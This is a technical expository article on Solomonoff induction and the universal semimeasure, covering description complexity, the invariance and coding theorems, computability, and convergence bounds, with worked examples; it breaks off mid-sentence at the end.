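# The universal semimeasure and Solomonoff-style priors: how shared algorithmic information shapes inductive inference

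## Strings, programs and description length

The universal semimeasure assigns each string of binary digits the probability that a universal computer prints it when tosses of a fair coin supply the program. Strings with short programs therefore receive high probability, and strings with no program much shorter than themselves receive very little. Prediction with this assignment is called Solomonoff induction, after the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Theorists use it as an ideal of inductive inference, a single starting point for learning any pattern that a computer could generate. It belongs to algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an individual object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The same measure applied to two objects gives the number of bits they have in common, and how far observations can support a hypothesis depends on that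 number.

Solomonoff published the idea in 1964 while seeking a formal theory of induction. Andrei Kolmogorov (1965) and Gregory Chaitin (1966) independently arrived at the same measure of complexity. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives their broad motives as information and randomness respectively. Kolmogorov wanted a quantity that would make sense for a single novel, to which he saw no obvious way to apply a probabilistic definition (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*). Solomonoff's presentation was not fully rigorous, according to Sterkenburg (2026) in *Solomonoff Induction*, and Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin supplied the precise framework from 1970 on. According to Levin's outline of the field, *Algorithmic Information Theory*, the difficulty was that programs may run forever, and ordinary probabilities did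 not match this behaviour. He let the probabilities add up to less than one, which is why the result is called a "semimeasure".

### Predicting without a model

A predictor sees bits one at a time and, before each, must state the probability that it will be a 1. After 0101010101, most people would bet heavily on 0. The axioms of probability don't justify this bet, because they constrain how probabilities relate to one another but don't determine the initial ones. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that one can restate any inductive problem in this form, including predicting tomorrow's weather, as the problem of continuing a sequence.

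The Bayesian answer begins with a list of hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, finite or countably infinite. Each hypothesis assigns to every finite string x a probability μᵢ(x) that the sequence begins with x. Each also has a prior weight wᵢ greater than zero, and the weights sum to at most one. The mixture of them all is

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

Once x has appeared, Bayes' rule changes the weight of hypothesis i from wᵢ to wᵢμᵢ(x)/ξ(x). The probability that the next bit is a 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. This equals the average of the hypotheses' predictions under their new weights.

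Suppose the hypothesis that every bit is 1 has weight 1/4, the hypothesis that the bits alternate starting with 1 has weight 1/4, and the hypothesis that the bits are tosses of a fair coin has weight 1/2. After the string 11, the products wᵢμᵢ(x) of each weight and the probability its hypothesis gives the string are 1/4, 0 and 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Dividing by their sum, 3/8, gives new weights of 2/3, 0 and 1/3, so the next bit is 1 with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6.

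| Bits seen | All ones | Alternating | Fair coin | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| 1111 | 8/9 | 0 | 1/9 | 17/18 |

The rule is mechanical, so any dispute is about which hypotheses to list and how to weight them. Had the sequence been 110110110…, only the fair coin would have remained after the third bit, and the mixture would have kept predicting 1/2 forever despite the obvious pattern. According to Sterkenburg, the establishment view among Bayesians is that this is unavoidable, because a prior expresses inductive assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others. Solomonoff proposed putting every computable pattern on the list. That requires a way to enumerate the patterns and a way to assign them infinitely many positive weights whose sum stays below one, and computer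 programs provide both.

### Programs that mark their own end

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that carries out one fixed procedure. A universal machine is a Turing machine that can imitate every other. For each machine T there is a fixed string of bits, called a prefix, and when the universal machine reads that prefix followed by any input p, it prints whatever T prints on p. Any general-purpose programming language is universal in this sense, given unlimited memory, and the prefix is an interpreter for the language being imitated.

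The programs here must be self-delimiting. The machine reads its program one bit at a time, from left to right, with no end marker, and the program is exactly the bits read by the time the machine halts. No halting program can be the beginning of another, because the machine would halt before reading the rest of the longer one. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) credits Levin and Péter Gács (both 1974) and Chaitin (1975) with this version of the theory. Bédard gives the example of four codewords, 0, 10, 110 and 111. The stream 0111010110 can only be split into 0, 111, 0, 10, 110, and a reader knows each codeword is complete on reaching its last bit.

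Now give every program p the weight 2^(−length of p), which is the chance that coin tosses spell out p. For the four codewords the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, with sum one. In general the sum cannot exceed one, a fact that bears the name of Kraft's inequality, and the proof is short. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) attaches to each program the set of all infinite bit sequences that begin with it. Under coin tossing that set has probability 2^(−length). The sets of two different programs cannot overlap, since a sequence in both would make one program the beginning of the other. Non-overlapping events have probabilities that sum to at most one. Without the self-delimiting condition the scheme collapses: there are 2^n strings of length n, each of weight 2^(−n), so every length would contribute a full unit and the total would be infinite. (The weights in the table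 above fit the scheme too. They are what the three hypotheses would get if their programs were 10, 11 and 0.)

The condition makes programs longer, because a program that contains a block of raw data has to mark where the block ends. One simple code writes n ones, then a zero, then the n bits of data, for 2n + 1 bits in all. A shorter method applies that code only to the number n and then writes the data plainly, which takes about n + 2 log n + 1 bits (logarithms are to base 2).

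### The complexity of a string

The complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints x on the chosen universal machine and then halts. Two strings of 1,000 bits can have very different complexities.

Let the first string, x, be 500 repetitions of 01. A program for x needs the number 500 and a loop that prints 01 that many times. The number has nine binary digits and takes 19 bits in the simple code, so K(x) is at most 19 + c, where c is the length of the loop in bits on the machine in use.

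Let the second string be a record of 1,000 coin tosses. A program can always quote the record in full. The length, 1,000, has ten binary digits and takes 21 bits to encode, so the program needs 1,021 bits plus a constant. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, gives the general bound K(x) ≤ n + 2 log n + c for strings of n bits. Almost no record has a much shorter program, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than 2^980 strings are under 980 bits long, and there are 2^1000 possible records, so fewer than one record in 2^20 (about a million) has a complexity below 980. Appearance is a poor guide to complexity, however, since a short program can print the first 1,000 binary digits of π, which also look like coin tosses.

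The shortest programs for different strings are all self-delimiting programs of one machine, so Kraft's inequality also applies to them, and the numbers 2^(−K(x)) sum to at most one over all strings. These numbers can therefore serve as prior weights. The universal semimeasure uses weights of this kind, but it counts every program for a string, not only the shortest.

### What "up to a constant" means

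K(x) depends on the machine. The invariance theorem, whose statement and proof many regard as the birth of the field according to Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, limits how much. For any two universal machines A and B there is a number C such that, for every string x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ C.

To see why, let q be the prefix that makes A imitate B. If p is a shortest program for x on B, then q followed by p prints x on A, so K_A(x) is at most K_B(x) plus the length of q. Swapping the machines gives the bound in the other direction. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, compare q to a compiler, written in LISP, that translates programs from Java. The length of q does not depend on x. Two quantities are equal "up to a constant" if they differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the strings. For probabilities, the constant becomes a factor,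 since c extra bits of program multiply a weight by 2^(−c), so ten extra bits divide it by about a thousand.

This is enough for claims about growth. The complexity of n alternating bits rises no faster than a multiple of log n on every universal machine, and that of n coin tosses rises, with overwhelming probability, roughly as n. The gap between them eventually swamps any constant. About a single string the theorem settles almost nothing, and Grünwald and Vitányi say outright that a statement of the form K(a) = b is not very meaningful. It is easy to build a machine that proves the point. Take the record of 1,000 tosses and design a new machine that prints it on reading the one-bit program 0, and that on reading a 1 passes everything after it to the old machine. The new machine is universal, the record now has complexity 1, and no other string has become more than one bit harder to describe.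 The invariance theorem survives because the old machine, to imitate the new one, needs a prefix that contains the record, so that C is itself about 1,000. (For the older complexity without self-delimiting programs, Gács notes that some optimal machine brings any given string down to 0.)

For any two fixed machines, the difference between the complexities per bit that they assign to a string goes to zero as the string grows. But if the machines are chosen after the string is fixed, the difference between the complexities they assign to it can, as Sterkenburg puts it, be literally anything. Whether some machines are more reasonable than others is disputed.

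### Shortest programs and shared information

No program computes K. The proof is a version of Berry's paradox about the smallest number that a phrase of some fixed length cannot describe. Grünwald and Vitányi suppose that a program for K exists and use it to build a second program, which takes a number m, searches for the first string of complexity at least m and prints it. The second program consists of a fixed part of c bits and an encoding of m, which takes about 2 log m bits. So a string of complexity at least m has a program of about 2 log m + c bits, which is impossible once m is large. K can still be approximated from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one found so far that prints x. This length can only fall, and it eventually reaches K(x), but we can't tell when it has because a shorter program may still be running.

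Let x* be a shortest program for x, the first in a fixed order if there are several. Running x* gives x, and the length of x* in bits is K(x). Conversely, given x and K(x), we can find a shortest program by running all programs of length K(x) in parallel until one prints x. So x* carries the same information as x and K(x) together, up to a constant. It can carry slightly more than x alone, because K(x) is not computable from x.

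The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine receives y as an extra input. If y is the record of tosses and x is the same record with every 0 and 1 exchanged, K(x) is about 1,000 while K(x|y) is a small constant. A program may ignore the extra input, so K(x|y) exceeds K(x) by at most a constant. Kolmogorov therefore proposed calling the difference K(x) − K(x|y) the amount of information in y about x. *Kolmogorov's Algorithmic Mutual Information Is Equivalent to Bayes' Law* (2019) retraces this argument for the older, plain complexity.

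The shared information of two strings, or mutual algorithmic information, puts that saving in symmetric form. With K(x,y) for the length of the shortest program that prints x and y as a pair, it is

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

which *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) glosses as the number of bits of description that the two can share when one describes them jointly. Suppose that x and y are 1,000 bits long and begin with the same 600 coin tosses, after which each continues with 400 tosses of its own. Separately they need about 1,000 bits each, and jointly about 1,400, so I(x:y) is about 600. Up to a constant, I(x:y) equals both K(y) − K(y|x*) and K(x) − K(x|y*), so that each string holds as much information about the other as the other holds about it. Grünwald and Vitányi attribute the identity behind this to Gács (1974), call its proof difficult, and point out that with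 plain x and y in place of x* and y* it holds only up to a logarithmic error that no proof can remove. Long agreement between two strings need not mean much shared information: two copies of the string with 500 repetitions of 01 match in all 1,000 places and share, up to a constant, only the K(x) bits that it takes to describe one of them.

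## How the universal semimeasure is built

Solomonoff wanted the hypotheses to include every computable pattern, with weights based on program lengths. A 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic rules out the most direct version of this plan. In Sterkenburg's reconstruction, Putnam required a universal prediction method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern. He proved that no method can meet both requirements.

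The proof takes any computable predictor and constructs a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability, or 0 in a tie. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and comparing the two probabilities, so the sequence is computable. (A program can't always tell whether two real numbers are exactly equal, but choosing any bit with a probability below 0.6 would work as well.) The predictor never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2, so it never does better than chance. For the mixture of three hypotheses in the table above, the first bit is 0, because the mixture gives 1 a probability of 3/4. This rules out every hypothesis except the fair coin, so every later step is a tie, the sequence is 0000…, and the mixture gives each later bit a probability of 1/2 forever.

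A mixture over all computable probability measures would detect every computable pattern. Such a mixture exists, since there are only countably many programs and so only countably many computable measures, but it is not computable, by Putnam's argument. It follows that no program can print a list of exactly the computable measures, because another program could use that list to compute the mixture.

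### Approximation from below

The same obstacle arises in the theory of computable functions, and Levin's solution is modeled on the one used there. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that return a value for every number, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. The function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and always return a value, so it should be on the list, but it differs from every function there. The contradiction disappears if the list also includes functions whose programs run forever on some inputs, and such a list is easy to produce because it can include every program. If the nth function never returns a value at n, neither does g, so g can be on the list.

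Levin relaxed the requirements on probabilities in the same spirit. A semimeasure ν gives the empty string at most 1 and satisfies

ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x)

for every string x, where a probability measure would satisfy both conditions with equality. It is lower semicomputable if some program prints, for each x, a rising series of lower bounds that converges to ν(x). The program gives no sign of how close it has come.

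Neither relaxation is enough without the other. Suppose a lower semicomputable ν had no missing probability. One could wait until the lower bounds for all strings of length n added up to more than 0.999, and each bound would then be within 0.001 of the true value. So ν would be computable, and Putnam's opponent would defeat it. A universal predictor that a program can approach from below must therefore leave some probability unassigned.

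The new class has a largest member, which is unusual. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper that first appeared in 1984, contrasts it with ordinary calculus. Given any positive numbers p(1), p(2), p(3), … with a finite sum, there are others, also with a finite sum, that eventually exceed them by any factor. One recipe is to divide each p(x) by the square root of the tail p(x) + p(x+1) + …, which tends to zero. For a computable distribution whose sum is exactly one, the tails are computable too, so the recipe yields a larger computable function and no computable distribution can be the largest. For a lower semicomputable function the recipe breaks down. Lower bounds on the tail give only upper bounds on its reciprocal, so the result need not belong to the class. Levin writes the largest member down directly.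 If r₁, r₂, r₃, … lists all lower semicomputable functions on finished strings whose values sum to at most one, it is

m(x) = r₁(x)/2 + r₂(x)/8 + r₃(x)/18 + …,

with the weight 1/(2i²) on the function numbered i. The weights sum to about 0.82. This m is the universal semimeasure on finished strings. The universal semimeasure M, which Solomonoff induction uses, applies the same idea to the beginnings of sequences.

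### Three constructions of M

One way to obtain M is to feed coin tosses to a machine. A monotone machine reads its input from left to right and writes its output from left to right, and it can neither reread the one nor erase the other. It may write some output, read more input, write again, and continue forever. Let U be a universal machine of this kind. M(x) is the probability that the output of U begins with x when coin tosses fill its input tape. As a sum over programs,

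M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p for x,

where p is minimal for x if the machine has read exactly p at the moment it writes the last bit of x. No minimal program for x is the beginning of another, so the sum is at most one. A computer can approach it from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−length of p) whenever one of them completes x.

Another construction is the Bayesian mixture from the previous section, where the hypotheses are all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν₁, ν₂, ν₃, … and the weights wᵢ are ones that a program can approach from below. One can also define M directly as any lower semicomputable semimeasure that is largest in its class up to a constant factor.

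That last property is called dominance. For every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν, there is a constant c > 0 such that M(x) ≥ c·ν(x) for all x. For the mixture, we prove this by dropping every term of the sum except wᵢνᵢ(x), which leaves M(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x). For the coin tosses, let q be the prefix that makes U imitate a machine T. The tosses begin with q with probability 2^(−length of q), and the remaining tosses are then T's input. According to *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors*, c can be 2^(−K(ν)) up to a constant factor, where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. If that program has 100 bits, M(x) is at least roughly 2^(−100) times ν(x), even when x is a billion bits long. The convergence of M's predictions depends on this inequality.

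The constructions agree because machines and semimeasures correspond. Gács states that every lower semicomputable semimeasure is the output distribution of some monotone machine, except at the empty string, since every output begins with it. In outline, the machine assigns each string x a set of infinite toss sequences. Whenever the lower bound on ν(x) rises, the machine enlarges this set, keeping it inside the set for the string one bit shorter. The condition ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x) guarantees that the set for x has room for those of x0 and x1. So a list of all monotone machines is also a list of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and grouping the toss sequences by the machine that their prefix selects turns the coin-toss definition into a weighted sum. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) proves that the converse also holds, so universal machines and mixtures of this kind give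 exactly the same functions.

The class of largest elements is slightly wider than the class of semimeasures that universal machines produce, though any two largest elements agree up to a constant factor. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, describes a largest element that gives 0 and 1 a probability of exactly 1/2 each as the first bit. A universal machine can't do this, because with positive probability the coin tosses make it imitate a machine that never prints anything.

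The coin does not have to be fair, either. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) shows that the class of functions stays the same if the input bits come from another computable source, provided that the source gives no single infinite sequence positive probability. Sterkenburg takes this as a reason to doubt the usual description of M as a formal version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. With a biased coin, a program's probability no longer depends only on its length. He argues that dominance is what provably makes the predictions good, and that it is unclear what simplicity adds.

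### A machine with five programs

A small machine V, which is far from universal, shows how the weights add up. It reads two or three tosses and then behaves as follows.

| Tosses read | Weight | What V does next |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | prints 1111… forever |
| 01 | 1/4 | prints 1010… forever |
| 10 | 1/4 | copies all further tosses to the output |
| 110 | 1/8 | prints 11 and stops |
| 111 | 1/8 | runs forever and prints nothing |

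V(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. The string 11 gets 1/4 from the program 00, 1/8 from the program 110, and 1/16 from the copier, which prints 11 only when the next two tosses are both 1, so V(11) = 7/16. The other values are calculated the same way.

| String x | V(x) | V(x0) | V(x1) | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 5/16 | 7/16 | 0 |
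| 10 | 5/16 | 1/32 | 9/32 | 0 |
| 11 | 7/16 | 1/32 | 9/32 | 1/8 |

Probability goes missing at the empty string because of the silent program, and at 11 because of the program that stops there. A silent program and a halted one have the same effect, since in both cases no further bit arrives. Hay (2007), in *Universal Semimeasures*, removes the air of defect by proving that every semimeasure with the value 1 at the empty string corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability measure over finite and infinite sequences together. For V, the output is exactly the empty string with probability 1/8, exactly 11 with probability 1/8, and infinite with probability 3/4. (Some work on agents goes further and reads the missing part as the probability of death.)

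After seeing 11, V gives the next bit a probability of 9/14 of being 1 and 1/14 of being 0, and assigns the remaining 4/14 to neither. V also illustrates dominance, because it gives at least 1/4 to every string of ones, however long. The program 00 contributes that 1/4 to each string.

### Normalisation and degrees of uncomputability

Solomonoff corrected for the missing probability by rescaling at every step. The normalised M divides the probability of x between x0 and x1 in the ratio M(x0) : M(x1). For V after 11, the next bit is 0 with probability 1/10 and 1 with probability 9/10. The result is a probability measure, and it keeps M's dominance because normalising never lowers a value.

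Instead of rescaling, one can discard every program that produces only a finite string, which in the example removes 110 and 111. The two methods can give different predictions even where no probability is missing. After a single 1, V gives another 1 the probability (7/16)/(3/4) = 7/12, and rescaling leaves this unchanged. Discarding the two programs changes it to 1/2, because the program that prints 11 and stops no longer adds its weight.

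Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, worked out how far each version is from being computable. The most important level is limit computability, which means that some program can keep revising its answer so that the answers converge to the function's true value. The revisions may go up or down, and there is no general way to tell when an answer is close.

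| Version | Probabilities of strings | Predictions of further bits |
|---|---|---|
| M | lower semicomputable | limit computable |
| Normalised M | limit computable | limit computable |
| M without programs of finite output | beyond limit computable | beyond limit computable |

The proof that M is not computable uses Putnam's argument. If M were computable, we could compute a sequence by always choosing the next bit to which M gives the lower probability, given the bits so far. M would then give the first t bits a probability of at most 2^(−t). But a computable sequence has a program, so by dominance M gives every initial segment at least some fixed positive probability, which contradicts the first bound once t is large enough.

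Predictions are harder to compute than M because they are ratios. The probability of a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x). A better lower bound on the numerator raises the estimate and a better one on the denominator lowers it, so the estimate can move in either direction. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no other method yields reliable lower bounds on the predictions either. If one did, a program could print 1s until the method established that the next bit is a 1 with probability above 1/2, then print a 0, and repeat. The program would always reach another 0, because a sequence that continued with 1s forever would be computable, and M's probability for the next 1 would approach 1. The whole sequence would therefore be computable, yet M would give a 1 probability above 1/2 at every 0, which contradicts the fact that M's predictions converge to the correct ones on any computable sequence.

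Removing the programs with finite output makes the result even harder to compute, since one must know which programs will eventually stop producing output. To prove this, Leike and Hutter designed a universal machine with one special program for every number n. The program prints a fixed label for n, then continues forever only if n belongs to a set whose membership is not limit computable. Anyone who could approximate the probabilities of the labels could decide membership. The proof covers only specially chosen universal machines, so whether the bottom row of the table holds for all of them remains open. Leike and Hutter require any ideal model to be at least limit computable, because no ordinary program can approximate anything beyond that level. M and its normalised form meet this requirement.

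Sterkenburg considers the requirement too weak to make M a usable method. To issue a prediction, someone has to stop the approximation. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's opponent defeats it. Otherwise, the procedure is not computable. He also asks why, once incomputable predictors are acceptable, one would not use the mixture over computable measures, which is simpler and has no missing probability. Levin's construction provides a class that contains its own largest member, but Putnam's dilemma still limits what anyone can run.

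### Finished strings and the coding theorem

On a machine with self-delimiting programs, m(x) is, up to a constant factor, the probability that random coin tosses make the machine print x and halt. The values of m sum to at most one over all strings, while those of M sum to at most one over the strings of any one length. M gives a string of n zeros at least some fixed positive probability for every n, because one program prints zeros forever. The value of m for that string must shrink towards zero as n grows, since a program that halts after exactly n zeros has to contain the number n in some form.

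The coding theorem connects m with the shortest program:

−log m(x) = K(x), up to a constant.

One direction of the coding theorem is immediate: the shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)) to m(x), so −log m(x) is at most K(x) up to a constant. The reverse bound, that K(x) is at most −log m(x) up to a constant, is surprising because m(x) might be large only because many long programs output x. Levin's proof constructs a short program for x even in that case.

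A machine computes ever better lower bounds on m for all strings in parallel. Whenever the bound for a string x first passes 2^(−n), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the machine reserves for x a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1. The stretch has length 2^(−n−1) and lies next to those already reserved. The stretches for x have total length less than m(x), so the stretches for all strings fit in the interval. Each stretch of length 2^(−n−1) contains all the numbers whose binary expansion begins with some block of n + 2 bits, and this block becomes a codeword for x. Given the block, a decoder repeats the computation until it finds the stretch containing those numbers, then prints x. The longest stretch for x yields a codeword of at most −log m(x) + 3 bits, and the universal machine needs a fixed number of additional bits to simulate the decoder.

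So if 2^50 different 150-bit programs print the same string, together contributing 2^(−100), that string also has a program of about 100 bits. The theorem also implies that the number of shortest programs for a string is bounded by a constant that is the same for all strings. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* credits Chaitin with independent work on the theorem.

### Where the shortest program falls short

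The monotone complexity Km(x), the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x, is the natural counterpart of K(x) for M. M counts this program, so −log M(x) is at most Km(x). Levin conjectured that the two are equal up to a constant, and Gács refuted this in 1983. The storage argument does not carry over because a program that prints x0 also prints x, so the codewords for a string and its continuations must be nested. The machine must assign codewords before it is clear which continuations will turn out to be probable, and it can't revoke them later.

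The gap is real but small. Gács showed that for infinitely many strings it exceeds a version of the inverse Ackermann function, which grows without bound but so slowly that it stays in single digits for any string anyone could store. This description of his result comes from *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability* (2009), in which Day proves a larger lower bound. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* shows that, up to a constant, the gap is at most the monotone complexity of −log M(x) rounded to an integer. When −log M(x) is about a million, this upper bound is about 20 bits.

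The two are numerically close but not interchangeable as predictors. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* proves that 2^(−Km(x)), which keeps only the shortest program, is not a semimeasure. On the machine V, for example, the shortest programs for 1, 10 and 11 all have two bits, so each string would receive 1/4, and the two continuations of 1 would together be twice as probable as 1. Along any computable sequence, such violations occur at all but finitely many steps, although their size shrinks to zero.

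The coding theorem may also fail for hypotheses, as opposed to strings. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* weights each semimeasure by the probability that random tosses begin with a code for it, which makes M exactly a mixture. A hypothesis with many long codes could then have a large weight even if it has no short code. Levin's construction needs a machine that detects each program for x as it finishes, but no program can check in general whether two codes generate the same semimeasure. The post therefore considers it likely, without proving it, that some hypotheses have much larger weights than the lengths of their shortest codes would suggest.

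### Samplers and continuous models

Many of the programs that M counts are samplers rather than descriptions of the data in the everyday sense. A sampler specifies a probability model and uses the rest of the input tape as a source of random numbers. The copier in V is the simplest example. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) distinguishes samplers from deterministic programs. Each input on which a sampler prints the data contributes a little weight, and Troiani and Murfet ask how large the total is when the model has continuous parameters.

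Bayesian statistics measures the support for such a model by the evidence Z, the average probability the model gives the data as the parameters range over their prior distribution. Z is an integral over infinitely many parameter settings, while M is a sum over finite programs. To connect them, Troiani and Murfet construct a sampler that chooses its parameters gradually. It starts with the whole parameter space as one cell. Before each observation, it divides the current cell if necessary, picks one of the parts with probability proportional to its prior weight, and draws the observation from the model at the centre of that part. The cells shrink fast enough that the error in the log probability of observation t is at most 1/t². These errors sum to less than π²/6, about 1.64, so the sampler gives any data sequence, however long, a probability within a factor of about 5.2 of Z. The proof assumes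 that the model is computable, varies smoothly with its parameters, and gives every outcome a probability above some fixed minimum. By dominance, −log M is at most −log Z plus a constant that depends on the model but not on the data.

Suppose a coin's bias is unknown but lies between 0.1 and 0.9, with every value in that range initially equally likely, and 1,000 tosses give 700 heads. Under the best-fitting bias, 0.7, the record of tosses takes about 881 bits to encode. Under the model's evidence, which is the record's probability averaged over all the possible biases, it takes about 886 bits, so not knowing the bias adds between four and five bits.

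In general this extra term grows as λ log n for n independent observations, apart from smaller terms. Here λ is the learning coefficient from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models in which different parameter settings can give the same predictions. In well-behaved models λ is half the number of parameters, so it is 1/2 for the coin. Troiani and Murfet prove an upper bound on −log M that includes this geometric measure of a model's simplicity alongside the length of the model's description. They prove no matching lower bound, and in many cases none can hold. If a short program can compute the best parameters, as it can for the bias 0.7, M also includes a sampler with those parameters built in. The extra term for that sampler does not grow with n, so on long enough records it contributes more to M than the sampler that has to find the bias.

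## Why its predictions converge, and how fast

Dominance keeps M(x) above a fixed fraction of the probability that any given computable measure assigns to x, however long x becomes. If that measure generates the data, this also limits how far M's predictions can stray from the correct ones, added up over all time. Solomonoff published the theorem in 1978. Let μ be the computable probability measure that generates the sequence, and let pₜ and qₜ be the probabilities that μ and M give to a 1 at step t, given the bits before it. Then

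expected value of (q₁ − p₁)² + (q₂ − p₂)² + (q₃ − p₃)² + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2)·K(μ), up to a constant.

The expected value is an average over the sequences that μ generates, and ln is the natural logarithm. The right-hand side does not grow with the number of steps, so the infinite sum of squares has a finite expected value. The sum is therefore finite with μ-probability 1, and when it is finite, its terms tend to zero and M's predictions converge to the correct ones.

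### The proof

The proof measures the error at each step by relative entropy. Suppose μ gives a 1 the probability p, while M gives a 1 the probability q and a 0 the probability r. Because M is a semimeasure, q + r may be less than one. The relative entropy of the step is

d = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/r),

which is the average, under μ, of the logarithm of μ's probability for the next bit divided by M's.

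Pinsker's inequality states that d is at least 2(q − p)². Since r is at most 1 − q, putting 1 − q in place of r can only make d smaller, so it is enough to show that

f(q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) − 2(q − p)²

is never negative. Its derivative is (q − p)·(1/(q(1 − q)) − 4). The product q(1 − q) never exceeds 1/4, so the second factor is never negative. The function therefore falls until q reaches p and rises afterwards, and at q = p it equals zero.

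The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is the sum of the logarithms of the next-bit ratios. (This assumes M is 1 at the empty string, as in the coin-toss construction.) Taking expected values gives the chain rule for relative entropy, by which the relative entropies of the first n steps add up to the expected value of ln(μ(x)/M(x)) over strings x of n bits.

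Dominance now supplies the limit. If M(x) ≥ w·μ(x) for all x, the logarithm is never more than ln(1/w). So, for every n,

2 × (expected sum of squared errors) ≤ expected sum of relative entropies ≤ ln(1/w).

*On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) states Solomonoff's bound as ½ ln(1/w). Since w can be 2^(−K(μ)) up to a constant factor, this is the bound above.

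The argument uses only the facts that M dominates μ and is a semimeasure, so any other predictor that dominates μ obeys the same bound with its own w. But the measure μ must have no missing probability, so the theorem excludes sequences that may end. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* suggests extending such sequences with filler bits, but does not check the details.

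### A 40-bit program and a biased coin

Suppose the universal machine U, after reading 40 particular bits, prints an infinite sequence and reads nothing more. That program alone keeps M(x) at 2^(−40) or more for every prefix x of the sequence, with no unknown constant, so the squared errors of M's predictions sum to at most 20 ln 2, about 13.9.

For a deterministic sequence we can also count errors directly. M(x) is the product of the probabilities that M gave to the correct bits, so it at least halves whenever the correct bit gets a probability of 1/2 or less. That can happen at most 40 times before M(x) reaches its lower bound. The number of smaller errors is limited for the same reason.

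| Probability of the correct bit | Bits lost per step | Largest possible number of such steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 or less | at least 1 | 40 |
| 0.9 or less | at least 0.152 | 263 |
| 0.99 or less | at least 0.0145 | 2,758 |

These bounds are the same for a thousand bits as for a trillion. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) extends the guarantee to whole blocks of future bits. As x grows, M(x) never increases and never falls below 2^(−40), so it converges to a positive limit. The probability M gives the next block is M(x) after the block divided by M(x) before it. Both values approach the same limit, so their ratio tends to 1, whatever the length of the block. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the corresponding result for probabilistic data. With μ-probability 1, M's probabilities for the entire future come to agree with μ's.

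Now let the data be tosses of a coin that lands 1 with probability 3/4. A program can generate such tosses from fair ones by reading two at a time and printing 0 if both are 0 and 1 otherwise. If the prefix that makes U do this also has 40 bits, then M(x) ≥ 2^(−40)·μ(x), and the expected sum of squared errors is again at most 13.9. Each prediction below 0.65 or above 0.85 adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so among infinitely many predictions, the expected number of such errors is at most 1,386.

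Hutter and Muchnik show that the total error is very unlikely to go far above the bound on its expected value. To measure the error at each step, they take the difference between the square roots of M's and μ's probabilities for each possible bit, square it, and add the results for the two bits. The expected total is at most ln(1/w), here 27.7, and the probability that the total exceeds ln(1/w) by c is at most e^(−c/2). The probability of a total above 47.7 is therefore at most about 1 in 22,000.

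Guesses based on M are also nearly as good as possible. Someone who knows the coin's bias guesses 1 every time and is wrong, on average, 2,500 times in 10,000. Hutter proves that the square root of the expected number of wrong guesses using M exceeds the square root of this minimum by at most √(2 ln(1/w)), which is about 7.4 here. Guesses based on M are therefore wrong at most about 3,300 times in 10,000 tosses, on average. In a million tosses, the limit is about 257,500 and the minimum is 250,000, so the largest possible excess falls from 32% to 3%.

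If a statistician starts from a smooth density over all possible biases, the expected total relative entropy has no constant bound and, according to Hutter, grows roughly as ½ ln n after n tosses. M eventually does better because the bias 3/4 has a positive weight of its own, but ½ ln n takes about 10^24 tosses to reach 27.7 nats, which equals 40 bits. For data sets of ordinary size, a 40-bit constant can therefore be a weaker guarantee than the slowly growing logarithm.

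### A bound for every sequence

So far we have assumed that a computable μ generates the data. If we measure errors by logarithmic loss, we can drop this assumption. A predictor that gave probability p to the bit that arrived incurs a loss of −log p bits. The losses along a string add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole string. Dominance then gives, for every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν and every finite string x,

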